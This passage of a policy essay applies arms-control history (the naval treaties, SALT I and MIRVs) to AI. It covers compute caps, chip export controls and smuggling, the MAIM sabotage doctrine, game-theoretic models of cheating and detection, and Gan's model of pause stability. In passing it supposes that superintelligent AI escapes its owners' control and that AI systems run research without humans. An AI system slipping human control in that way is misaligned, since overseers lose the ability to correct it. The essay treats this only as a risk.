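Japan accepted a battle fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and in return the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. Jervis considered this perhaps the most ambitious attempt ever to strengthen both sides' defences at once. Japan's fleet would be too small to defeat America's far from Japan. An American fleet heading for Japan would have no fortified bases beyond Hawaii, and Japan could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked to wear that fleet down on the way. The freedom to build these ships helped make the limit on its battle fleet acceptable to Japan.

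Competition then moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit their number, and navies began building them at or near the maximum size. In 1930 the same powers met in London to cap the smaller ships too, and Japanese admirals objected strongly. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States held out for 60. By then the ratios had become a source of suspicion as well as reassurance. A Japanese spokesman said that the ten-point difference would make an American attack possible, and that his people would wonder why the Americans insisted on it.

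Aircraft carriers are a more awkward case. In *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, Péczeli (2024) counts them with battleships among the ships that competition moved away from, and the treaty did cap them. But the United States had only one carrier in 1922, an experimental ship of about 11,500 tons, so its cap of 135,000 tons allowed a more than tenfold expansion. The treaty also let each navy convert into carriers two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped. The Americans converted the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

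Navies would surely have built carriers without the treaty, though perhaps more slowly. Péczeli faults the treaty on different grounds, arguing that the United States and Britain neglected their navies because they expected further agreements to follow. She says they built less than the treaty allowed, which left them less able to deter Japan in the 1930s. If she is right, the treaty led the two democracies to restrain themselves more than it required. Japan, by contrast, pushed against the treaty's limits and left the naval treaties at the end of 1936.

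### Launchers and warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in 1972, known as SALT I. One limited defences against missiles, and the other froze the number of long-range missile launchers (silos on land and tubes on submarines) at about 1,710 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The second agreement also barred each side from hiding its launchers from the other's satellites.

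SALT I did not limit warheads. Both countries were developing missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States went on fitting them to its existing force, and by the late 1970s that force looked roughly like this:

| American missile | Launchers | Warheads on each | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
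| Minuteman III, on land | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Older types, on land | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Poseidon, on submarines | 496 | about 10 | 4,960 |
| Polaris, on submarines | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| **All** | **1,710** | | **7,274** |

(Many Polaris missiles carried three warheads, but all three fell on one target, so the table counts them as one.) The United States had increased the number of separate targets its missiles could hit from about 1,700 to more than 7,000 without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union followed a few years later. SALT I allowed it 308 very large missiles, which alone could carry 3,080 warheads at ten each.

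The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, before SALT I was signed, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The companion agreement kept those defences very small, but the MIRV programme continued. Once SALT I capped launchers, each side had an extra reason to put as many warheads as possible on each one.

The danger came from the ratio of warheads to launchers. Suppose two sides each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left, while its victim still has 500. If each missile carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 of its victim's missiles by firing 200, and it keeps 800. Jervis warned in 1978 that relying on such missiles could recreate the most dangerous of worlds, in which even a peaceful state is tempted to strike first.

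How far this happened depended on where each side put its warheads. More than two-thirds of the American warheads in the table were on submarines, which are hard to find, and Jervis thought submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate at the time to destroy many military targets. The Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on land, where they were more threatening and easier to attack.

### When the substitute is worse

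SALT I fits the realist argument almost perfectly. The superpowers agreed to limits, kept to them and went on competing, arguably in a more dangerous way. Even *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, which favors arms control, acknowledges that START, a later nuclear treaty, would cut little, leaving each side with about as many strategic weapons as it had when talks began in 1982.

States also compete over what to limit. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) observes that states often use negotiations to pursue competitive aims "all in the name of peace", such as by proposing equal limits on a technology that favours the other side. A state that is good at building submarines, for example, would have reason to want a treaty limiting battleships.

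Defenders of redirection can answer that a rule can be worth having without shrinking a rivalry, as long as it closes off something worse than what replaces it. The substitute is an improvement if it costs less, gives states less reason to strike first or allows more time to respond to a breakout, meaning a violation intended to win a lead before the other side can answer. Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* draws a similar distinction between arms races. It judges a build-up by whether it is the best way for a state to make itself secure, and concludes that some build-ups are.

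By this test the Washington treaty did fairly well for about a decade. It ended a battleship race that none of the three powers could easily afford, and cruisers without fortified bases were a weaker threat across the Pacific than rival battle fleets would have been. The SALT I freeze did worse, because it limited launchers and not the number of warheads on each missile. When both sides add a single-warhead missile, each gains one warhead but has one more silo to destroy, so a first strike gets little easier. Adding warheads to existing missiles makes a first strike much easier, because it adds no new silos to destroy. A cap on warheads per missile would have pushed both sides towards single-warhead missiles, which are safer. Still, MIRVs were coming anyway, so the freeze can fairly be blamed only for the extra warheads it encouraged.

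The test is weak because nobody can observe the race that a treaty prevented, so the treaty's defenders can always claim that it would have been terrible. Their claim is more credible if, before signing, they name the competition likely to replace that race and explain why it would be less dangerous. American negotiators could have done this in 1972, since the United States was already deploying MIRVs.

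### What limits on AI would encourage

A cap on training compute would push developers towards better algorithms. Suppose algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a model trained at a ceiling of 10^24 operations would be as capable as one trained with 8 × 10^24 at the start. Governments could lower the ceiling each year to compensate, but after ten years it would be about a thousand times lower, and inspectors would have to watch far smaller groups of machines.

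Work on algorithms is a worrying substitute for building larger data centres, which is slow and hard to hide. A few researchers can have a good idea without anyone outside noticing, so the response window, the time a rival has to act before a breakout becomes decisive, could shrink. But companies and governments already work hard on algorithms, so only the additional effort would be due to a cap, as with MIRVs. A cap might even slow algorithmic research if researchers need very large training runs to find out which ideas work. How much they need such runs is probably the most important unknown in judging a training cap.

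Developers could also use more compute to run models after training, by letting a model work longer on each problem or by running thousands of copies at once. A training cap alone would not prevent this. This substitute may be less dangerous, since the advantage lasts only while the chips are running and large numbers of chips are hard to conceal.

Thresholds that trigger scrutiny raise a milder version of the problem. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a growing consensus around thresholds of 10^26 to 10^27 operations, above which developers would have to test models for catastrophic dangers. It expects the powers to keep fighting over "chips, capital, and capability", and says governments must review the threshold as algorithms improve. Otherwise developers are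 likely to train just below it, much as navies built cruisers to the 10,000-ton limit.

When a rule limits one use of AI, states may turn to another that the rule still allows. If only a human may order a nuclear launch, a state can still use AI to judge whether an attack is real and recommend a response. An officer with a few minutes to decide might then approve whatever the system recommends. The government would have kept its promise, but much of the danger the promise was meant to remove would return. Similarly, a ban on weapons that choose their own targets could lead states to build weapons whose operators approve each target in a second or two. Negotiators could specify how much time and independent information the human must have, but such rules would be much harder to check.

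Péczeli thinks that states should restrict the most destabilising uses of new technologies rather than their development. She suggests, for example, that nuclear powers promise not to launch cyber operations against one another's nuclear command systems, and deter cheating by threatening to respond in kind. Her approach suits the United States better than a cap on training compute would. The country has, by her account, a marked advantage in making advanced semiconductors, and a cap would shift competition away from the field where that advantage matters most.

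## The case for denial and threats instead of treaties

Someone can accept the whole realist argument against treaties and still want limits on AI. A strong enough state may be able to impose limits on a rival without relying on the rival's consent or good faith, either by denying it the means to build advanced AI or by threatening to wreck what it builds.

### Keeping a rival behind

Denial works through the supply chain. The few companies that make chips for frontier training depend on tools from even fewer suppliers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China since 2022. In November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. These controls slow only the state that is behind, unlike the treaty ceilings that Dodge and Hochberg oppose, so that state has a strong incentive to evade them.

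A state can use a lead in AI to repair its own defences as well as to dominate its rival. McGuire (2026), a former Biden administration official who worked on chips, makes the defensive case in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* He was writing in the week that the National Security Agency warned that advances in AI threatened some existing encryption, which takes years to replace. If the American lead is one year, McGuire reasons, the world has less than a year to replace that encryption before Chinese models pose the same threat. With a two-year lead, far fewer systems would still be exposed. On this argument, even a temporary lead is worth having, so the objection that nobody can dominate AI for good does not defeat it.

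The controls have leaked. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate committee that he believes smugglers are moving computers with the company's chips into China (Cirrone 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis 2026) counts four federal cases since 2025 involving shell companies and false paperwork. Huang did not say how many chips had got through, and McGuire says the total is still unknown.

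Senators asked repeatedly about Megaspeed, a Singapore company. It became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after the United States tightened its rules to block sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026), which summarises McGuire's analysis, Megaspeed then had no customers and no experience running data centres. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It later gained the Chinese company Alibaba as a customer, raised billions of dollars and spent about as much on AI chips. Suppliers could ship to it without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sale list in June 2025, but other firms reportedly kept supplying it. Huang testified that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was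 diverting chips.

The November rule is meant to close this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for data centres that sell "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. They also need one to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and meets certain conditions. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to judge whether it works. McGuire points out that Chinese companies inside the United States can still buy AI chips without a licence.

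Smuggling cases are ambiguous evidence about whether the controls work, because they show that the controls can be evaded but also that Chinese buyers cannot get all the chips they want legally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would have bought a million advanced chips in a year without controls. Under controls, it smuggles in 200,000 and makes the equivalent of another 200,000 at home. The controls would still have cut China's supply by 60 per cent, despite the smuggling.

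China's domestic chip production is the harder problem in the long run, because it can't be stopped at the border. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Chinese makers held 41 per cent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent. These shares do not measure China's total computing power, and the Chinese makers' share rises automatically when the United States blocks Nvidia's sales. But each chip that China learns to make weakens a future American threat to cut off supply.

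Denial also depends on more cooperation than its supporters tend to admit. China does not have to agree, but Singapore's customs officers, Taiwanese and South Korean chip factories and the Dutch toolmaker ASML must all cooperate. One bill before Congress would ban the export of a whole class of ASML's machines to China. American pressure can secure much of this cooperation, though the companies lose sales by complying.

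### What a lead costs to keep

If the aim is to stay ahead, any rule that slows American companies can seem to help China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety oversight to move faster and expects that speed to make it secure. Abiri accepts that security is the goal but argues that giving up oversight doesn't achieve it.

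The bargain makes sense only if the lead lasts, if removing rules speeds up development, and if the extra speed improves security more than the loss of oversight harms it. Abiri disputes all three conditions. The measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a government may give up lasting protection for an advantage that disappears within a year. Well-designed rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Systems released without safeguards can help an adversary spread propaganda or a small group build a biological weapon.

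The point about lasting leads is the best supported, though test scores are a rough guide. Two models can score almost the same on a test that is easy for both and still differ greatly on harder work. As McGuire's encryption example suggests, a few months can also matter a great deal if the leader uses them well. The claim that regulation helps innovation is weaker because Abiri relies on the history of environmental standards for cars, where firms had years to adapt and nobody feared a military defeat in the meantime.

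Abiri's argument is compatible with export controls. A government can restrict chip sales to China while regulating its own companies strictly, and a secure lead would give it more room to regulate. The argument counts against the common claim that a country must choose between export controls and strict regulation.

Denial becomes more dangerous if it succeeds, because a state that expects to stay permanently behind has less to lose by attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

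### Threatening to disable a bid for dominance

The second approach tries to use this danger as a restraint. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

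Suppose the United States starts a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. China fears that the result could defeat its nuclear deterrent, and it cannot rely on American promises, so it has a reason to stop the project early. It might begin with spying, then move on to covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks, and finally strikes on data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. If both governments expect this, neither can count on a bid for dominance succeeding. Hendrycks and colleagues think the powers are in this situation by default, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy.

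They reject a voluntary moratorium because it gives wary states no way to stop a state that cheats. They also reject an American project to monopolise superintelligence because it assumes that rivals would not intervene.

For the threat to keep the peace, each side must be able to see the other's project. This is fairly easy at present, because frontier data centres are enormous and give off a lot of heat. The projects must also stay vulnerable, so under the strategy, states would not harden them heavily against sabotage. They would also build large data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

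The threat must also be credible. MAIM's threat is more credible than a nuclear one because a government can hack a rival's training run without risking its own cities the way a nuclear launch would. Lastly, each side must know roughly what would provoke the other. The main threshold that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, each generation designing the next. Ordinary uses of AI, including helping human researchers, would fall below it.

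Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM works by pre-emption, whereas nuclear deterrence works by retaliation. A saboteur does not have to prove who did what, or to survive a first strike. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison helps their case less than they suggest, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A government thinking of bombing a data centre in China or the United States would have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation.

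### Objections to sabotage as a deterrent

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state has little reason to obey the threat, since it loses its project whether it complies or is sabotaged for refusing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that keeps going, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose a less alarming route to the same technology. They add that a state that refused all talks would reveal its intentions, and others could then consider "sober next steps". This answers part of the objection, but those next steps presumably mean something worse than sabotage, so what would deter a really determined state is the prospect of war.

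David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could choose an earlier threshold if those projections are wrong. An earlier threshold would leave more time to respond, but it would also cover more ordinary research and so produce more disputes about whether anyone had crossed it.

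Other critics worry about mistakes. Jason Ross Arnold points out that states can see little of each other's AI work and that capabilities can jump suddenly, and Rehman and colleagues fear attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers and that MAIM reduces them through talks and inspections. They are right about the race, but a doctrine of attacking on warning will turn some intelligence errors into attacks that a more patient policy would have avoided. Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vague thresholds, noting that nobody has tested exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. Vagueness may work better there, because a national blackout is easier to recognise than an automated research programme.

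The demand that AI projects stay vulnerable to attack may be the least realistic part of MAIM. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller lists ways to discourage an attack on an AI project. One is to harden and conceal the facilities, which states are supposed to avoid under MAIM. This creates a security dilemma, because measures that protect a laboratory's models from criminals also protect them from foreign saboteurs, and a foreign government may see those measures as preparation for a bid for dominance.

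In the same collection, James Fearon disputes the premise of these arguments. Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could destroy all of a careful rival's nuclear weapons or stop every one it launched, because the task is too complex, nobody could test the plan beforehand, and the defender could use decoys and other means of delivery. If Fearon is right, no AI project threatens a nuclear power's survival, and sabotaging one would be reckless. Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly feared losing its deterrent might attack anyway.

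### A race that realists should not want

Under MAIM, the danger of a race is a reason to threaten rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from almost the same premises but draw the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The argument that the United States should race also depends on these assumptions, but if they hold, a race is extremely dangerous even for the leading state.

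Racing causes problems before either side wins. If China can steal American research, it keeps up and the United States gains little from the race, but if it cannot, it may attack to avoid being left behind. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways out of this dilemma: China does not understand what is at stake, the United States hides its progress, or China thinks it may win. If China does not understand the stakes, the United States has no reason to race. Hiding so large a project is unlikely to work. For China to think it may win, the race must be so close that neither side can spare time for safety.

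The winner would then have to control what it had built. A decisive advantage requires a very sudden jump in ability, since rivals would otherwise catch up, and such a jump leaves little time to develop methods of control. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a handful of people overwhelming power over their own country, which could end constitutional government in a democracy that won the race.

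Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a trust dilemma, like the stag hunt, and that verification could therefore prevent the race. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did, but their text describes the payoffs given here.) If q is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10q for restraint and 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, for racing. Restraint is better whenever q is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent.

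Another example in the same paper points to a much higher figure. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build one.

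The two thresholds differ because the payoffs make winning alone barely better than a general race, while the second example counts only one of the dangers of winning. If war and a seizure of power at home raise the total risk of building to 40 per cent, then 60 per cent confidence in China is enough. The case for cooperation therefore depends mostly on how bad victory would be. A government that trusts its engineers and its constitution will keep racing, and an offensive realist would be even harder to persuade.

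### Reassuring a rival that might attack first

Perhaps the leader can stay ahead and persuade others that it will not use its lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might do this. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering whether the rival could earn that trust. They argue that restraint is in the leader's own interest because a preventive war would be very damaging even for the winner.

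Verbal assurances alone would achieve little, and Patell and Guest show why an expensive gesture can fail too. Suppose the United States spends a fortune to signal peaceful intentions. A peaceful government would pay to avoid being attacked before its AI was ready, but an aggressive one would pay at least as much, because it expects to gain more once the AI is ready. China therefore cannot tell from the spending whether the United States is peaceful.

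A better signal has to attach a serious penalty to later aggression, and AI makes this difficult in two ways. A penalty that looks huge today might be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. And a government that is sincere now may change its mind once it could get away with conquest, or lose an election before then.

To address the first difficulty, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how American AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. They admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept the stronger measures today. Weaker ones might still be enough,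 because a rival will probably be unsure whether decisive superiority is possible, and a modest reassurance could keep it from gambling on war.

Denial conflicts with reassurance, because it is hard to convince China that an American lead is harmless while American officials say China must never overcome it.

### Whether a stable threat is already a rule

If MAIM worked, it would resemble a rule in most respects. Both sides would know that a fully automated research programme was out of bounds, and each would hold back because it expected to lose by going ahead. The rule would bind them through incentives rather than law, like the superpowers' tacit restraint over anti-satellite weapons.

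A rule also has to protect those who keep it. The threat to sabotage a project that crosses a line gives a rival reason to stay behind it only if its data centres are safe when it does. That promise is hard to believe because, as Hendrycks and Khoja observe, military cyber units prepare disruptions against rivals even when little is at stake. If China expects the United States to sabotage its AI work whatever it does, it gains nothing by restraint, and the two states would still fear each other without sharing any standard of conduct.

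That standard does not yet seem to exist, since Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They recommend creating it through talks about thresholds, inspections of data centres and, in the more stable versions, verification and enforcement. A realist who turned to threats because treaties seemed hopeless would end up negotiating over much the same things as a treaty's supporters. Export controls are further from being a rule between rivals. They legally bind American companies but set no standard that China could meet to have them lifted, so China has good reason to evade them and little reason to hold back in return.

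## When the cost of breaking a rule exceeds the gain

A penalty for cheating, whether sabotage, sanctions or a renewed arms race, restrains a state only if the state expects to lose more by cheating than it gains. The simplest version of this calculation requires three numbers.

### The gain, the loss and the chance of getting caught

A state that secretly breaks a rule gains G if nobody notices and loses L if its rival catches it, which happens with probability p. Compared with keeping the rule, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. The state therefore does better to keep the rule when p is greater than G/(G + L).

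If the gain from cheating (G) is 10 and the loss if caught (L) is 20, the probability of detection (p) must exceed one third to deter cheating, so inspectors who missed half of all violations would still be effective. If G is 100 and L stays at 20, p must exceed 0.83. Realists worry that AI resembles the second case. Cheating on an AI cap may gain a state far more than hiding a few missiles, while the available penalties are much the same. For a one-third chance of detection to be enough when G is 100, governments would have to raise L from 20 to 200.

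The probability p has to cover every step between the violation and the penalty. If inspectors find 80 per cent of violations but governments act on only half of those, p is 0.4. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought his colleagues were neglecting the second step. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences, and he repeated the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, quotes his warning that even excellent inspection fails against a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

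### Punishment in a repeated game

Rivals can punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate with it again. The earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs (3 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone cheat and 0 for its victim) show when that is enough to deter cheating. Suppose each state follows a policy game theorists call a grim trigger, keeping the rule until the other breaks it and then breaking it in every later round.

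How well it works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that the agreement will stop mattering. A government that discounts the next round by 5 per cent and sees a 90 per cent chance that the agreement will still matter then has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

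Keeping the rule forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 for restraint and 5 − 4δ for cheating. Restraint is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a state gains in the round when it cheats, and the denominator is the difference between its payoff from cheating a partner that still complies and its payoff from racing a partner that retaliates.

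Suppose the victim takes k rounds to notice. The cheat collects 5 in each of those rounds before its payoff falls to 1, and by the same algebra, deterring it requires δ^k ≥ 0.5. It must therefore value a payoff in the first round after exposure at least half as much as the same payoff today. The minimum δ is about 0.71 for a delay of two rounds, 0.84 for four, and 0.94 for twelve.

A threat to punish forever is hard to believe, because after a breach both sides would gain by going back to the rule. A shorter punishment can be enough. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and detection after one round, a cheating state loses more from two rounds of mutual defection than it gained by cheating. If detection takes four rounds, the punishment has to last eight. Slower detection therefore requires harsher threats, which are less believable.

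Both calculations assume that the victim can still punish the cheat when it finds out. Suppose instead that a secret AI programme wins a permanent advantage in three rounds and the rival needs four to notice. The cheat then gets 5 in every round, which is more than the 3 it would get from restraint, whatever the discount factor. Patience makes cheating more attractive in this case, because a patient state puts more value on a permanent advantage. The total gain from cheating over restraint is 2/(1 − δ), which is 4 when δ is 0.5 and 20 when δ is 0.9.

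A rule can survive in this case only if the rival is likely enough to act in time. Let p be the chance that the rival catches the breakout early and reduces the cheater's payoff to 1 per round. Ignoring what the cheater gains before exposure, restraint is better when 5(1 − p) + p is below 3, so p must exceed one half. This is the original inequality with G and L both equal to 2. When a breakout can win for good, the repeated game becomes a single bet, and the length of the response window matters more than how much either side values the future. For similar reasons, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that AI agreements relying on verification alone could become unstable and dangerous.

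Whether AI can deliver such a victory is disputed. If Fearon is right that a careful nuclear power would survive even a very advanced rival, that power can still punish the rival after a breakout. The repeated game then applies, and cooperation is easier to sustain.

### Why a lasting agreement is hard to negotiate

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that caring about the future can make it harder for states to reach an agreement, even though the theory of repeated play suggests that it should make cooperation easy. States have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and they usually disagree about which one to choose.

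In his model, two states must pick one of two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. Each holds out until one gives in, and meanwhile both are worse off without an agreement. Once they have a deal, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cheating goes unnoticed for a while.

The enforcement half of the model applies the rule above in continuous time instead of rounds. The discount rate multiplied by the detection delay must stay below a limit set by the payoffs, about 0.69 for those used here. A government that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year could tolerate a delay of nearly seven years, but at 50 per cent a year it could tolerate only about 17 months. Between equally powerful states, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce than an even one, because the state with the worse terms loses less if the deal collapses. If a treaty gave one state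 3.5 per round and the other 2.5, the second would need a δ of 0.625 to keep it, instead of 0.5.

Caring about the future has the opposite effect on bargaining. A state that expects to live with a treaty for decades has more to gain from better terms and loses less by waiting for them. Fearon gives an example in which each state's preferred deal is worth 20 per cent more to it than the other deal, and both discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. By the same formula, the average wait doubles to two years if the discount rate is halved, and rises to five years if the rate stays at 10 per cent but each state's preferred deal is worth twice as much to it as the other.

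Fearon uses this to reinterpret the arms race of the 1950s. In a 1955 memorandum, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles refused a deal mainly because he was waiting for better terms. Fearon accepts that fear of Soviet cheating also played some part, because the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory and the United States did not yet have reconnaissance satellites.

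An American government that expects its lead in AI to grow has the same reason to wait as Dulles did. The two governments may therefore lack an AI treaty because they disagree over its terms, even if both think they could enforce one. But Fearon's result is strongest when states can choose between only two deals. If they can keep offering compromises, bargaining theory allows both quick agreement and long delay. A cap on training compute could be set at any level, so governments would have many possible compromises to propose and to argue over.

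In the model, states that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously, so existing treaties are mostly ones that states thought they could enforce. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a related argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states generally comply with their agreements and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but they attributed much of this compliance to the way states write treaties. In Fearon's summary, states cooperate only as deeply as they expect to be able to enforce. High compliance with modest rules is therefore weak evidence that states would keep a rule that required large sacrifices.

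### Gan's clock

The response window for AI depends on how fast a cheater can catch up. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers the most complete calculation so far in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan wanted to test proposals such as Plan A, from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

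Gan's example is a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. (The real American lead over China is about seven months, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.) Both sides stop making their AI more capable but keep doing safety research and serving customers. The danger is that the follower secretly resumes development and overtakes the leader while the leader is still paused.

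A follower six months behind needs about twelve months to catch up. At first it advances mostly by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, but it has less to copy as it gets closer. In a simplified version of the model, the gap starts at 100 units and the follower closes about 16.6 units a month, 13.2 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. At that pace it would catch up in six months. Once the gap is down to 50, though, diffusion brings only 6.6 units a month. The last stretch depends mainly on the follower's own research, so catching up takes twelve months instead of six.

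The twelve months shrink during the pause, even if both sides comply. Gan assumes that the world keeps installing chips and that compute doubles every six months. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, so each side's research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 faces the same gap as at the start but has four times the research capacity, so it would catch up in 5.74 months. A government that watched only the performance of the two sides' models would see an unchanged lead and miss that the follower could now close it faster.

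Gan assigns payoffs to find out when the pause stops being worth keeping. He assumes that each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, and that it expects half of that control unless one side breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. Similar calculations give 3.2 for a successful breakout, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances.

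These numbers fit the inequality at the start. A state that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2 − 2.5) and loses 1.5 if its rival catches it in time and the race resumes (2.5 − 1.0). To deter cheating, the chance of timely detection must therefore be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

Each country pays for monitoring, and a higher chance of detection costs more. When the response window is twelve months, a 32 per cent chance of detection within it costs each country about 0.86. As the window shrinks, the cost rises because inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, so it will pay at most that much for monitoring. This is enough for a 32 per cent chance of detection only if the window is at least 6.89 months long. Gan calls this minimum the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month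 18.9 of the pause.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Value of a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

In month 24 the two countries could still deter each other, but the monitoring would cost more than the pause is worth to them.

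Negotiators could make the pause last longer by also committing the follower to match the leader's safety research, provided inspectors can check that it does. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under the pause by about a third. The pause becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and the pause lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring cuts the critical window further, to 3.45 months, and supports the pause until month 31.8. By then, so little of the 36 months remains that the leader would restart before a cheat could overtake it. Doubling the cost of monitoring makes the pause unworkable from the first day.

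A pause breaks down sooner if governments respond slowly or the rivals are closely matched. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the pause holds only until month 10.9. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost of monitoring the two would never agree to pause. Export controls that keep China short of chips would therefore make a pause easier to enforce, even though they give China less reason to trust the country proposing it.

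### How much weight the dates can bear

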